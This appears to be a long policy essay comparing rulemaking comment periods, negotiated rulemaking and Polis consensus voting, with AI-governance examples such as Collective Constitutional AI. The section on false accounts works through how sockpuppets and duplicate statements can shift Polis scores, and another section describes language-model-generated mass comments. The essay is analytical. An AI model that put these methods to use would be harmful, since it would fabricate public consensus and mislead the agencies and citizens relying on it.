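Supporters of negotiated rulemaking promised faster rules and fewer court cases. An earlier study had found that four negotiated EPA rules took 2.1 years on average, compared with 3.0 years for the agency's more substantial rules in general. Coglianese examined all 12 negotiated rules that the EPA had finished and found an average of 2.8 years. When he added three unfinished rules, treating them as completed at the end of 1996, the average rose to 3.1 years. Negotiation also required more concentrated work from participants than an ordinary rule usually does.

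Philip Harter, an administrative lawyer and early advocate of the method, called these findings "meaningless" and "fundamentally flawed". He argued that Coglianese had made negotiation look slow by relying on published notices, and pointed to agencies that had proposed a rule long before they decided to negotiate. Coglianese replied that he had counted time only from when an agency announced its plan to negotiate, which answers that objection.

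Harter was right that a change in the law had delayed one of the 12 rules, on leaks from chemical equipment. Without that rule, the average falls to about 2.6 years. But new laws delay ordinary rules too, so excluding such cases from only one group would make the comparison unfair. A sample of 12 is too small to rule out a saving of a few months, but it doesn't support the larger time savings officials had claimed.

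The results on lawsuits were worse for supporters of negotiated rulemaking. Coglianese found that people challenged six of the 12 negotiated EPA rules in court, compared with about a quarter of all EPA rules (Government Executive, *Study*, 1998). If negotiated rules had the same 25% risk as other rules, the probability of six or more challenges would be about 5%, so the higher rate could be due to chance. If negotiation had cut the risk to 10%, the probability would be less than one in a thousand. A large reduction is therefore hard to reconcile with the data, unless the EPA chose unusually contentious rules for negotiation. Coglianese considered that possibility and concluded that his comparison was fair.

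Harter also objected that Coglianese had overlooked differences between lawsuits. The EPA's rule on cleaner petrol gives some support to both men. The committee included the car, oil and renewable fuel industries and environmental groups, and one report called its 1991 agreement "nearly litigation-proof". Within ten days of the final rule in 1994, Texaco and the American Petroleum Institute had sued over the EPA's plan to publish data about individual refiners. Two more oil companies challenged technical details, which the EPA corrected. It settled with Texaco and the institute. These suits didn't show that the oil industry rejected the whole rule, and Coglianese says a lawsuit doesn't necessarily mean the process failed.

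A trade association for companies that transport fuel by road, which had no representative on the committee, also challenged the rule. The rule made its members liable if the fuel they carried for refiners didn't meet the standard. The EPA agreed to revise that part too. Five irrigation districts also challenged the Grand Canyon deal in court, because they bought electricity from the power plant and expected to pay more for it. They lost, but only after a year and a half of uncertainty.

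The committee's members accepted the terms in 1991, but their agreement did not show that drivers would accept the new petrol. Drivers complained about its price, and some reported headaches and dizziness that they associated with an additive, MTBE. Newspapers later reported that MTBE had contaminated groundwater. Venezuela and Brazil also persuaded the World Trade Organization that the rule discriminated against foreign refiners.

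Negotiation can also create new disputes. The American Petroleum Institute later complained that the rule's second-phase limits on nitrogen oxides violated the negotiated agreement. The EPA answered that the committee had dealt only with the first phase, and eventually rejected the complaint.

### Whether the participants were satisfied

Even if negotiation doesn't prevent lawsuits, people may accept a rule more readily when they have helped to write it. Freeman and Langbein (2000) shift attention to this possible benefit in *Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit*. Langbein and Cornelius Kerwin, an expert on rulemaking, had already studied participants' satisfaction.

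Kerwin and Langbein (1995) studied eight EPA negotiations, seven of which were successful. Of the 101 people they interviewed, 78% said the benefits of taking part exceeded the costs. EPA officials gave the process the highest ratings, while environmental groups were significantly less satisfied.

Only six of the 101 interviews came from the failed negotiation. Kerwin and Langbein also left out a particularly bitter negotiation, on protecting farmworkers from pesticides, because they had trouble finding participants to interview. One party had walked out of those talks, and the rule took nearly seven years. The interviews therefore probably make negotiation look more satisfying than it was.

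The researchers then interviewed about 50 people who had taken part in six ordinary EPA rulemakings. Of these, 76% said the benefits of taking part had at least equalled the costs, compared with 85% of those who had negotiated. The difference was not statistically significant, according to Coglianese, who saw a draft of the results. The results are useful evidence about organised participants, but the researchers didn't interview the fuel carriers or the drivers.

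### Unanimity and group-aware consensus

A negotiated rulemaking committee and a Polis conversation can both end in "consensus", but the word means different things.

| | Negotiated rulemaking | Polis |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to agree | Every committee member, unless all accept a lower threshold | Nobody in particular; the score rises as more people in each opinion group agree |
| What they agree to | The text or main terms of a proposed rule | One short statement at a time |
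| What one opponent can do | Block the consensus | Lower a statement's score slightly |
| Whether people can trade | Yes | No |
| Whose objections may go unnoticed | People with no representative on the committee | People who don't vote, and small minorities within a group |

The difference matters most for a small group with a serious problem. In the imaginary Polis conversation, the screen-reader users' complaint about the chatbot warning scored close to zero. On a negotiating committee, a single representative from an organisation for blind people could refuse to agree until the companies fixed the problem. The companies might well give in, because the fix could be cheap and they would want the representative's agreement on other terms.

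This veto blocks the committee's consensus but not the rule, because the agency can still write a rule by itself if the talks fail. A member's bargaining power therefore depends on what the agency would probably do alone. In the Grand Canyon case, the EPA had already made a proposal that neither side liked, which gave both a reason to negotiate. If the companies expected the agency to drop the chatbot rule if talks failed, they could refuse every offer and keep the status quo.

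A committee can also agree unanimously because the people whom the rule would burden are absent. Chatbot companies might want a warning in every medical answer to protect themselves from lawsuits, while doctors' organisations might want it to protect patients. The thousands of users who are tired of warnings probably have no organisation representing them. A Polis conversation that attracted enough of these users could reveal their opposition.

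These users could still object when the agency published the agreed text for comment, but by then the text would be harder to change. If the agency cut the number of warnings, the doctors' organisations could accuse it of breaking the deal and might withdraw their support for the rest of the rule.

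## Who takes part, and how each process can be manipulated

Nobody on the imaginary negotiating committee represented people who were tired of chatbot warnings. Polis conversations and comment periods are usually open to anyone, but only some people hear about them, and fewer have the time or interest to take part. Open access also makes it easier to create fake participants.

### When a viewpoint is missing

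Polis handles low turnout on one side quite well, as long as enough people from that side take part to form a group. In the conversation about chatbot warnings, 76 people in the group of 80 and four in the group of 20 supported Statement X, which required a warning in every medical answer, giving it a group-aware consensus score of 0.21. If only ten people from the small group had taken part, and two had agreed, overall support would have risen from 80% to 87%, but the score only to 77/82 × 3/12 = 0.23.

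If nobody from the small group had taken part, Polis would still have divided the other 80 people into at least two groups. If it made two groups of 40, each with 38 supporters of Statement X, the score would be (39/42)² = 0.86. The report would show nearly everyone in both groups agreeing on a statement that most of the absent people reject, and nobody could tell from the votes that a group was missing.

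A large turnout doesn't solve this problem. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026), a study of 119 Polis conversations, reports that Aufstehen, a left-wing movement, ran the German conversation with over 33,000 participants in 2018 to ask its early supporters what it should stand for. Even agreement across every opinion group came only from people drawn to that movement. This was what Aufstehen wanted to know, but a government couldn't treat it as a national consensus.

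Small and colleagues report that the organisers of the Uber conversation stopped recruiting once they had at least as many participants as a typical opinion poll. But even that many volunteers are no substitute for a random sample.

Some conversations are much smaller. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes one about AI regulation in Taiwan, in which 104 people had voted by 17 December 2024 and Polis found five opinion groups, averaging about 20 people each at most. The 44 people who attended a workshop in Taipei three days later were self-selected. A view held by a tenth of the population could easily be missing from both the conversation and the workshop if the people who hold it don't follow technology policy. Yet Gelauff finds that organisers, journalists and researchers routinely present Polis's groups as a finding about a public.

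People also choose whether to comment on a federal rule, but one person is enough to put a reason on the record. A nurse could write that many of her older patients use chatbots through a speaker with no screen, and that when a warning is long, they give up before they hear the answer. The agency would have to consider her point even if none of those patients had ever heard of the rule. She could submit the same point to Polis, but its score would depend on the votes of the people who took part.

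An agency can still miss a reason during a comment period. If nobody makes the nurse's point, the agency's own staff may think of it, but the agency generally has no duty to answer it.

### The fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the FCC proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. It received about 22 million comments. New York Attorney General Letitia James later found that about 18 million were fake, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021).

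The FCC received fake comments both for and against its 2017 repeal of net neutrality rules. Broadband for America, a coalition of internet providers and trade groups, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that produced 8.5 million fake comments for the repeal, or about 50 cents each. A 19-year-old college student used software to submit 7.7 million comments against the repeal under false names. Investigators couldn't trace another 1.6 million fake comments against it.

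The industry had already sued to stop the rules and lost, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press. Its coalition hired six marketing companies to collect comments from real people in return for prizes such as gift cards. Instead, the companies made up responses and attached the names of real consumers. One company copied the details of about 1.4 million people from records stolen and put online in 2016, according to the BuzzFeed News article *A New Report Details A “Secret Campaign” That Spawned Millions Of Fake Comments About Net Neutrality*. The Attorney General found that the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs, but found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud.

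A simple count would have been useless because fakes made up over 80% of the docket, and the totals mostly measured how much money and software each side had used. An agency that weighs reasons doesn't need the totals, because it has to answer an argument only once even if 7.7 million comments repeat it. The student's comments didn't save the rules. The industry got its repeal, but the FCC had proposed it before the industry's fakes arrived, so the outcome doesn't show that they persuaded the agency.

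Fake comments still take up staff time. If a person spent ten seconds on each of 22 million comments, reading them would take about 30 years of full-time work. Software can remove exact copies quickly, but staff then have to check that it hasn't removed anything original. The Administrative Conference of the United States warns that managing such comments badly can delay a rule. Someone who wants to keep the existing rules may therefore gain from a flood of comments even if they persuade nobody.

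Weighing reasons also doesn't protect an agency against false evidence. A single comment could mislead the agency if a competitor invented the engineer's conversation records to discredit a company's chatbot. The conference points out that a false name matters most when the commenter claims first-hand knowledge. For example, an official might give extra weight to a comment about screen readers because its author says he is blind.

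The conference accepts that a comment under a false name can contain a useful point. If an agency relies on such a comment, the conference recommends that the agency put a version without the name in the docket and disclose that it has done so when it publishes the final rule. Relying on the comment is reasonable if it makes an argument that officials can check themselves, such as that two clauses contradict each other, but risky if it gives a personal account.

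### False accounts in Polis

Polis results depend on who votes, so false accounts can change them directly. The simplest attack is to join a small opinion group. Suppose an attacker wants Statement W, which would require companies to report every case of harmful advice, to come first, but only nine of the 20 people in the small group support it. The attacker opens five accounts and votes with the group on other statements, so that the software places the accounts in it. The attacker then uses each account to agree with Statement W and disagree with Statement Y (one warning per conversation), and casts no vote on Statement V (publishing how often answers carry a warning).

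| Statement | Small group's real votes | With five false accounts | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 11 of 20 agree | 11 of 20 agree | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Y | 14 of 20 agree | 14 of 25 agree | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| W | 9 of 20 agree | 14 of 25 agree | 0.45 | 0.55 |

Statement Y's new score is 57/82 × 15/27 = 0.39. Statement W moves from third place to first and now appears to have majority support in both groups. The false accounts make up less than 5% of the total and lower overall support for Statement Y only from 70% to 67%. If they had joined the large group instead, Statement Y's score would have fallen only to 0.45. Polis gives groups equal weight to protect minorities, but this also makes the smallest group the easiest to attack.

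The attacker needs to know how the group votes. If the organiser shows participants the full map, any participant can click on a group and see the statements that set it apart. The attack gets harder as the conversation grows, because the attacker would need 500 false accounts to produce the same effect in a group of 2,000.

An attacker could also try to create a group. Suppose 15 false accounts vote identically on dozens of statements and Polis treats them as a third group. If they all reject a statement, its score is multiplied by 1/17, and if they all support it, by 16/17, so they can give one statement 16 times the score of an otherwise equal one. This is easier to notice than joining an existing group, because real people rarely agree on everything. Polis also might not give the accounts their own group.

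Research on Community Notes, which also looks for approval from people who usually disagree, suggests that coordinated attacks are realistic. *Gaming Consensus* (2026) explains that requiring support from opposing sides gives some protection, because fake votes from one side aren't enough, but shows that a coordinated group can fabricate agreement between the sides. The attack targets only the core algorithm, and X adds other defences. In simulations reported in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025), coordinated raters completely suppressed the notes they targeted once they made up about 20% of all raters. Polis uses a different formula, so this figure can't be used as a safety limit for it.

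### Duplicate statements and coordinated voting

Near-duplicate statements can change the groups. Suppose a conversation has ten statements on unrelated questions, each dividing people evenly, so that each accounts for 10% of the variance in the votes. If someone adds nine rewordings of one statement and people vote the same way on all ten versions, that question now accounts for 10/19, or 53%, of the variance. The map's main axis and the groups will then reflect how people voted on that question.

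An attacker could use this to break up a group of opponents. Suppose the repeated question is whether the government should build its own medical chatbot, and people's answers are unrelated to their views on warnings. Polis might then find two groups of 50, each with 40 supporters of Statement X, so its opponents would be a minority in both. The statement's score would be (41/52)² = 0.62, about three times the original 0.21, although nobody had changed their vote on it.

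People also submit duplicates innocently, and Small and colleagues say this becomes more likely as a conversation grows. They suggest showing people similar existing statements as they type, so that they can vote on one of those instead. This would help honest participants, but against a determined attacker, a moderator has to recognise that ten differently worded statements mean the same thing.

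Real people can coordinate their votes too. An organisation might send its members a link to the conversation with instructions on how to vote, much as it would send them a form letter. Members could also make Polis show a new statement less often by passing on it. If the first ten voters all pass, the statement's estimated probability of agreement and the term that penalises passes are both 1/12. With the same extremity as in the earlier examples, its priority is (1/12 × 1/12 × 1.2 × 3)² ≈ 0.0006. Polis would be about 1,000 times as likely to show somebody the popular statement described earlier (priority 0.636). Polis's report might list the new statement among those with many passes, but few people would have had a chance to vote on it.

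### Manipulation by the organiser

An organiser can influence the result without fake accounts by choosing the seed statements, moderating submissions and, as Gelauff points out, deciding whom to invite and remind. An official who wants the chatbot rule to pass could seed ten statements about how often warnings should appear and none about whether they should appear at all. Opponents could submit a statement on that question, but a moderator could reject it as off-topic.

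Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis relies on "benevolent moderators". They have considered letting participants moderate, but worry that some would use this power to suppress others.

Published data make abuse easier to detect, because an outsider can read the rejected statements and recalculate the scores. But Gelauff found that the exported votes aren't enough to reproduce the groups in a report, partly because the software starts each calculation from the previous one. An analyst who gets different groups from the same votes can't tell from the difference alone whether anyone interfered.

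Agencies also shape their own consultations by writing the proposal, choosing the questions and deciding how to summarise the comments. But if an agency ignores an awkward comment, the comment stays in a public docket, where a journalist or a court can find it. Courts do not routinely review a Polis organiser's choice of seed statements.

Gelauff left out two of 271 conversations because of concerns about the integrity of their votes. Others may have been manipulated without being detected, because carefully run fake accounts leave few traces. Many Polis conversations also have little at stake, and people would have much more reason to cheat if the results determined a federal rule.

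### Identity checks and recruited samples

Agencies have less need to check who is commenting, since they don't count votes. Regulations.gov checks that commenters are human, which makes automated submission harder, but it doesn't require them to prove their identity. The Administrative Conference of the United States recommends letting people ask an agency to remove comments that someone else submitted in their name. After the FCC case, three of the marketing companies agreed to pay $4.4 million, slightly more than the industry had spent on the whole campaign, according to Axios.

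Polis needs stronger identity checks because it has to prevent one person from voting many times. An organiser can require a social media login, but the same person may have several accounts. Checking people against an official register would work better, but it would cost money, exclude people without the right documents, and discourage people who don't want a government to know their opinions. Those people may well share a viewpoint, so the check could remove a real group along with false accounts. It also wouldn't stop real people from voting as an organisation tells them to.

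Organisers can instead recruit a sample and send each person a private link. Anthropic did this when it used Polis to draft principles for a language model with about 1,000 American adults, chosen to be representative. A recruited sample keeps out false accounts and removes much of the self-selection. But recruiting people, and often paying them, is expensive, and some will still refuse.

Random selection also leaves out nearly everyone with unusual knowledge. If one adult in 10,000 knows how companies test chatbots, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including even one. The engineer would probably never be invited, though that hardly matters when the organiser wants to know whether people will put up with the warnings.

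A cheaper option is to ask participants about themselves through the voting system. Gelauff describes using statements such as "I currently own a cat" as background questions. An organiser could compare the answers to several of these with census figures to see who is missing, though people running false accounts can lie. Gelauff also advises organisers to clean the data and run their own analysis after voting ends. They could look for accounts that voted identically or joined in a sudden burst, and check whether removing them changes the ranking.

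### Machine-written comments

Language models let one person write thousands of comments that don't look like copies. Tech Policy Press' *Fake net neutrality comment campaign a harbinger of automated disinformation to come* reports that in 2019 a Harvard student used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to submit nearly 1,000 comments during a comment period on Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Models are much better now. Software that removes duplicates may fail to group a thousand letters that make the same point in different words.

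Spangher and colleagues tested how closely comments written by language models resemble real ones. Their benchmark, DOCKETBench, consists of 558 federal rulemakings. Five models commented on the proposed rules, and other models compared the claims in those comments with the claims of real commenters.

Depending on the model, only 18% to 30% of the claims in its comments matched a claim that a human had made about the same rule. The models imitated people's style and general line of argument much better, with matches of 65% to 82%.

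They also argued differently. These are the results for GPT-5 mini, as percentages of claims:

| Type of claim | GPT-5 mini | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the agency to modify the proposal | 85.9 | 43.8 |
| Opposes the proposal outright | 5.1 | 30.4 |
| Uses a procedural argument | 60.3 | 15.7 |
| Appeals to values | 4.5 | 26.6 |
| Draws on experience | 0.8 | 5.8 |

When a model and a commenter addressed the same point, the researchers recorded whether they took the same side. All five models agreed most with government or industry commenters, and four of them agreed least with labour unions. GPT-4o mini agreed with government commenters 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was smaller for GPT-5, which agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%, so the bias may be weaker in later models, which the benchmark didn't cover.

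DOCKETBench measures whether a model's claims resemble human comments, not whether they are correct, so a low match rate doesn't mean the unmatched claims were bad. If a model noticed the flaw in the chatbot test and no human had, DOCKETBench would count that as a failure to match.

The question in the test was also how each rule should change, which is more likely to draw suggestions than outright opposition. Someone who wanted to flood a docket would tell the model which side to take. Spangher and colleagues found that asking a model to write as, say, a labour union changed its position more than its arguments. A campaign could therefore easily produce thousands of comments against a rule, but they would probably contain few of the facts that real opponents know.

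Officials would still have to read machine-written comments. Language models commented on 78% to 99% of each proposal's provisions, while human commenters addressed 46%. A specialist can now usually read every distinct comment on a provision because there are so few. A thousand machine-written comments spread across a whole rule could make this impractical, and officials could miss an engineer's comment among plausible remarks about definitions and deadlines. The machine-written comments might also cite the right clauses and statutes, so staff would have to check whether each point was significant before ignoring it.

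The conference advises agencies to label computer-generated comments where they can, but says they are hard to tell apart from human ones. It also notes that the law invites comments from "interested persons", which leaves some doubt about the status of text that no person wrote. But a ban on machine-written text would hurt honest commenters. A shop worker who knows that a stocking requirement will make food spoil could use a model to find the right clause and explain the problem in terms the agency has to answer. In DOCKETBench, GPT-5's match rate rose from 18% to 25% when the researchers gave it facts taken from other human comments. This suggests that the model lacked information more than writing skill, and the shop worker could supply such information.

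DOCKETBench didn't test Polis statements, but the same habits could distort a conversation if an organiser asked a model to write the seeds. Most of the seeds would probably be adjustments to the chatbot rule, such as clearer definitions or a longer deadline, and few would be calls to abandon it. Early participants would then vote mainly on mild statements that people on both sides could accept. The report might show broad agreement on the details of a rule that a large group didn't want at all, unless someone in that group wrote "Scrap this rule" and the moderator let it through.

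## Using both methods on one rule, including rules for AI behaviour

An organiser can use Polis at one stage of making a rule and collect written reasons at another. Taiwan tried this at national level with vTaiwan, the process that included the Uber conversation. Small and colleagues consider vTaiwan the most consequential use of Polis in government.

### How vTaiwan divided the work

vTaiwan came out of the Sunflower Movement of 2014, in which students occupied Taiwan's parliament for 22 days over a trade agreement with China. That December a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked a community of volunteer programmers called g0v to build a platform where the whole country could discuss policy. In return she offered to let the results bind the government, as Barry (2016) recounts in *vTaiwan*.

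Participedia's *vTaiwan* (2021) describes four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Who judges the reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | People suggest an issue at a weekly meeting | A government body and vTaiwan's facilitators decide whether to take it up |
| Opinion | For about a month, people read background documents, question ministries in an online forum and vote in Polis | Officials answer the questions, but nobody has to assess the reasons behind the votes |
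| Reflection | Invited stakeholders and experts hold a livestreamed meeting | The people at the meeting, led by a facilitator |
| Legislation | Organisers turn the "rough consensus" into a guideline or a bill | The government, and parliament if there is a bill |

People could use the forum to raise points that didn't fit into a Polis statement, and ministries had promised to reply within seven days. An engineer who doubted a planned test could have put her doubts to an official while everyone else voted on what the rule should achieve. But she would have been criticising an idea rather than a draft, because the drafting came last. After the opinion stage, two in-person meetings were held to decide whether to move on or go back and collect opinions for another month.

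In an interview that Barry quotes, Tsai said, "If a consensus forms online, then the issue is settled." By this account, the livestreamed stakeholder meeting took place only if there was no consensus, so a popular statement based on a mistake could have become policy without anybody having to defend it face to face. But Barry lists the meeting as a regular phase, so Tsai may have been describing only some cases.

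### How often the government acted on the results

People who write about vTaiwan often say that 80% of its cases led to action. The figure appears in g0v's *vTaiwan project (info) page*, a draft of the project's own publicity. The page counts 26 cases up to February 2018 and says that 80% of them, which would be about 21, led to "some decisive government action". It doesn't define that phrase, which could cover anything from a new law to a guideline.

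Other accounts make stronger claims. Plurality's *The Life of a Digital Democracy*, which Audrey Tang co-wrote, reports 28 issues, 80% of which led to "legislative action". According to Participedia, the government carried out over 80% of vTaiwan's proposals. Noveck's *Was vTaiwan such a big flop, after all?* describes the 26 cases as 26 pieces of national legislation that over 200,000 people helped craft.

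Tang's answer in January 2020 suggests there were fewer laws than that. In a transcript on archive.tw (2020), an interviewer asked whether "26 pieces of legislation" was still the right figure. Tang replied that the number hadn't changed but that a few had moved from draft to law. A case on e-scooters, still under way, had produced agreement among stakeholders but no regulation.

The figure of 200,000 people is also doubtful. Participedia gives it as the size of vTaiwan's mailing list and reports that individual Polis discussions had between 350 and 2,300 participants. Even if each of the 26 cases had attracted 2,300 different people, the total would be under 60,000.

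The 80% also covers only issues that the government agreed to discuss, since it could reject others at the proposal stage. Most concerned the digital economy, where ministries may have wanted new rules anyway. In Madrid, residents have submitted 28,000 proposals to the city's online platform since 2015, and Noveck reports that one became policy. Who chose the issues probably explains much of the gap between the two platforms.

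It's also hard to tell how much of vTaiwan's success came from Polis. Its first case, on the law for closely held companies, went from consultation to an act of parliament in three months in 2015, before vTaiwan had adopted Polis. A later case on online alcohol sales used Polis, and Barry credits the process with ending a six-year deadlock in three to five months.

### The promise to accept or explain

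At the end of the process, the Taiwanese government was supposed to act on the points that most people had agreed on or explain, point by point, why it couldn't yet do so. This duty resembled an American agency's duty to answer significant comments, but it covered only points of consensus. A person whose sound objection never became one could expect only a reply in the forum.

The promise had no legal force either. Plurality says vTaiwan declined partly because the government had no mandate to respond, and also cites the pandemic and the amount of volunteer work. Jason Hsu, a former legislator who helped create vTaiwan, said that nobody had used the platform for a major decision since 2018. Noveck quotes him as saying that legislators "don't take it seriously" because the government doesn't have to adopt the results. Tsai had made her offer when the government badly needed to regain public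 trust. Once that pressure eased, ministries could avoid giving explanations by not sending vTaiwan any issues.

The Computational Democracy Project's *vTaiwan* still describes a process that a government unit runs and officials must attend. People Powered's more recent *vTaiwan’s hybrid approach to digital deliberation with AI* reports that in 2025 vTaiwan had five to seven active volunteers, about 50 participants per event and no direct government support. Its organisers had no figures on how many policies they had influenced.

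These volunteers now connect votes and reasons more closely than Polis does alone. They run a Polis conversation, take the most divisive statements to a meeting held in person and online, and ask people to explain their votes. They also use language models to summarise each group's views, and participants vote on whether the summaries are accurate. Such checks are necessary because a model that changes who a statement is about can easily ruin an objection. At one event, the organisers had a model remove offensive wording from people's statements about fraud, and it replaced an ambiguous slang word for "driver" with "Basic labor of the fraud gangsters".

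The fraud discussion took place in December 2024, five months after the law came into force. To get an official response, the volunteers used Join, the government's own petition platform, where officials must reply to any proposal with enough supporters. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Trailblazers of digital participation* gives the threshold as 5,000. The vTaiwan proposal reached that number, and the organisers expected a follow-up meeting in October 2025. On Join, the chatbot engineer would need 4,999 other people to sign before an official had to reply, whereas an American agency would have to answer her even if no one else supported her.

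### Voting before the agency writes a draft

American agencies already have some encouragement to try combinations like this. In its 2021 recommendation on mass comments, the Administrative Conference of the United States says new technologies "may offer new opportunities to engage the public", as part of the comment process or as a supplement to it. It hopes they will bring in communities that can't easily take part in the usual way. The recommendation isn't binding and leaves the timing open. Another recommendation adopted the same day gives guidance on when and how to ask the public about alternatives before publishing a proposal.

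Suppose the agency with the chatbot rule first uses Polis to ask the public a broad question: "What should happen when people ask chatbots about their health?" The conversation produces the scores from the earlier example, 0.21 for a warning in every medical answer and 0.47 for one warning per conversation. The agency drafts a rule requiring one warning per conversation, adds the test of 500 questions and publishes the proposal for comment. The engineer then explains the flaw in the test, and the agency has to answer her.

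This order gives people who are tired of warnings their best chance to affect the rule. If the agency had proposed a warning in every answer and learned later that these people were annoyed, it might have needed a new round of comments to change the proposal. The agency would also have to consider a wider range of rules, because participants could suggest ones it hadn't thought of.

However, a good comment can lead the agency to change the rule that people voted for. Suppose a pharmacist writes that a parent might ask about a sore throat in the morning, see the single warning, and return to the same conversation in the evening to ask how much medicine to give a child. The agency might sensibly add a second warning for questions about doses, but the votes for one warning don't show whether people would accept two. The agency also couldn't reject the pharmacist's point by citing the score of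 0.47, because the voters hadn't considered that point.

### Voting on the draft during the comment period

The agency could instead publish its draft and open Polis and the docket for the same 60 days, with a seed statement in Polis for each main provision, so that people vote on actual clauses. Those who only want to register annoyance could do so without signing a form letter, and supporters, who often have little reason to write, could simply vote in favor.

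Staff could also move points from one channel to the other. If the engineer's comment arrived in the second week, they could write a short Polis statement about long conversations and see how people responded. If many participants passed on a technical statement in Polis, staff could invite its author to submit the evidence as a comment.

The main drawback is that people vote before anyone has debated the draft. Suppose 70% of participants approve of the test in the first week, and the engineer's comment arrives in the seventh. The 70% measures support for a test that people assumed would work. An official under pressure to finish could still quote that figure in the final rule as evidence that the public was satisfied.

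The agency would also need to decide whether a Polis statement legally counts as a comment. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people submit "views" as well as data and arguments, so participants could reasonably believe that a statement on an official website did count. If it did, a moderator who rejected it would remove a view from the agency's consideration. The safest course would be to explain in the notice how the agency will treat statements, and to put all of them in the docket, including the rejected ones.

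Live scores could also make campaigns worse, because publicly ranking each clause would encourage people to see a comment period as a referendum, a belief that worries Pierce.

### Voting on rival answers to an objection

A third option is to hold the vote after the agency has read the comments and decided which objections are sound. Suppose it accepts that the test misses long conversations. It could add long conversations to the test, or have an independent auditor read a sample of real ones. Either would fix the flaw, but the audit would let a stranger read what people have told a chatbot about their health. Evidence can't settle whether that is tolerable, so the agency has a good reason to put the choice to a vote.

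Suppose somebody also adds the option of leaving the test alone, and 100 people vote, again in groups of 80 and 20:

| Answer to the objection | Agree, group of 80 | Agree, group of 20 | Group-aware consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add long conversations to the test | 60 | 12 | 0.44 |
| Have an auditor read real conversations | 56 | 5 | 0.19 |
| Leave the test as it is | 64 | 16 | 0.61 |

The third answer wins, perhaps because it sounds simple and cheap, but it leaves the flaw in place, so the agency has to exclude answers that don't work before the vote. Without the third answer, the result is useful. The longer test has majority support in both groups, while 61% of all participants would accept the auditor but only a quarter of the small group would.

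Officials who can exclude answers could remove a popular option by calling it unworkable, so they should publish their reasons for each exclusion before voting starts. They should also let people comment on the results. Otherwise the final rule would rely on new information that nobody outside the agency had been able to criticise, which is one of the reasons the smoked fish rule failed.

A late vote can do little to change a rule's basic aim. Participants who want no warnings at all would be choosing between two ways of testing for them. If the winning answer differed too much from the original proposal, the agency would need another comment period, and people might reasonably wonder why it hadn't asked them earlier.

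### Collective Constitutional AI

AI developers also write rules for how their models should behave. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) describes an attempt by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to base such rules on public input. They used Constitutional AI, an existing method that trains a language model to follow a written list of principles, its "constitution". A recruited sample of about 1,000 American adults used Polis to write statements about how an AI system should behave and to vote on them. The researchers took the statements with the highest group-aware consensus, merged those that overlapped and reworded them as principles. They then fine-tuned a model to follow these principles.

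The constitution excluded statements that divided the groups, including opposing views on whether an AI system should put the common good before individual liberty. Nobody had to reply to the people who wrote them, because private organisations ran the project as research and selected statements by score. "Most people in one group disagreed" is a fair explanation for leaving out a statement of preference, but it isn't an adequate reply to a substantive objection. If a participant had written, "Telling an AI to be impartial won't help when one side has its facts wrong," and the statement had received a low score, a principle about impartiality could have gone into the constitution without anyone considering whether the participant was right.

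The project held its vote before drafting the constitution and had no comment period afterwards. Adding one would have been fairly easy. The researchers could have published the draft for a month, invited written objections and replied to the significant ones before training the model.

### What OpenAI and governments published in response

OpenAI has asked people about rules it had already written in its Model Spec, a public document describing how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* says that the company revised the text using feedback on the first version, along with findings from research and real use. The company also ran pilot studies with around 1,000 people and said it wanted much broader public input in future.

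OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of over 1,000 people around the world on how the company's models should behave. OpenAI compared their views with its Model Spec and found that respondents largely agreed with the document. It changed the document in response to some of the disagreements, and listed both the changes it adopted and those it declined.

Polis identifies points on which participants agree, while OpenAI looked for places where participants disagreed with its text. OpenAI's approach is better suited to finding rules that need reconsidering. Publishing the changes it declined also lets outsiders criticise those decisions. But the company was responding to patterns across a survey, so one person's well-supported objection would have had little effect.

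Written consultations give a lone expert more room to make a case, but they don't guarantee a reply. In early 2025 the White House invited written comments on its planned AI Action Plan and said it received more than 10,000. It put the comments online and published the plan in July without responding to individual objections. The legal duty to respond didn't apply because the plan was a policy document, not a regulation. An engineer who had commented could check whether the plan included her suggestion, but if it didn't, she couldn't find out why.

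In a smaller example from Taiwan, vTaiwan held an event on AI governance in December 2024 and presented the results at a National Human Rights Commission consultation in March 2025. Peter Cui, vTaiwan's programme coordinator, told People Powered that some of this feedback appeared in the commission's recommendations on Taiwan's draft AI law. His account is encouraging, but it concerns the suggestions that succeeded, and it is easier to judge how a consultation treats objections by looking at the ones it rejected.

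### Reasons from a developer that no court reviews

The Administrative Procedure Act binds only government agencies, so an American court cannot set aside a company's rules for its own model on the ground that the company ignored a significant comment. A developer could still promise to follow a similar procedure, in which it publishes a proposed change to its behaviour rules, accepts written objections for a few weeks, and posts the final text with a reply to each significant objection.

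The promise would have some effect even without a court. To write a reply, somebody at the company has to read the objection closely enough to say what is wrong with it, and may discover that the objection is right. Outsiders could also check the reply. If the company told the engineer that its warnings also worked in long conversations, anyone with access to the model could test that claim. This is an advantage over many government rules, whose effects may take years to appear.

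OpenAI could also turn an objection into a test. It checks how well its models follow the Model Spec with a "challenge set" of examples, and plans to add cases from real use that its models and the document don't yet handle. The engineer's conversation records would be an obvious addition. If OpenAI added them and published the pass rate, she would learn more than she would from a polite written reply.

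The weak point is that the company would decide which objections to its own product are significant. It would be most tempted to dismiss as vague the objections that were most expensive to address. Agencies face a similar temptation, but they know that a judge may later read the comments they dismissed. The company could reduce the problem by paying an outside panel to read a random sample of unanswered objections and publish any that deserved a reply. The panel would need access to all the objections, and a fixed term so that the company couldn't replace it after an awkward report.

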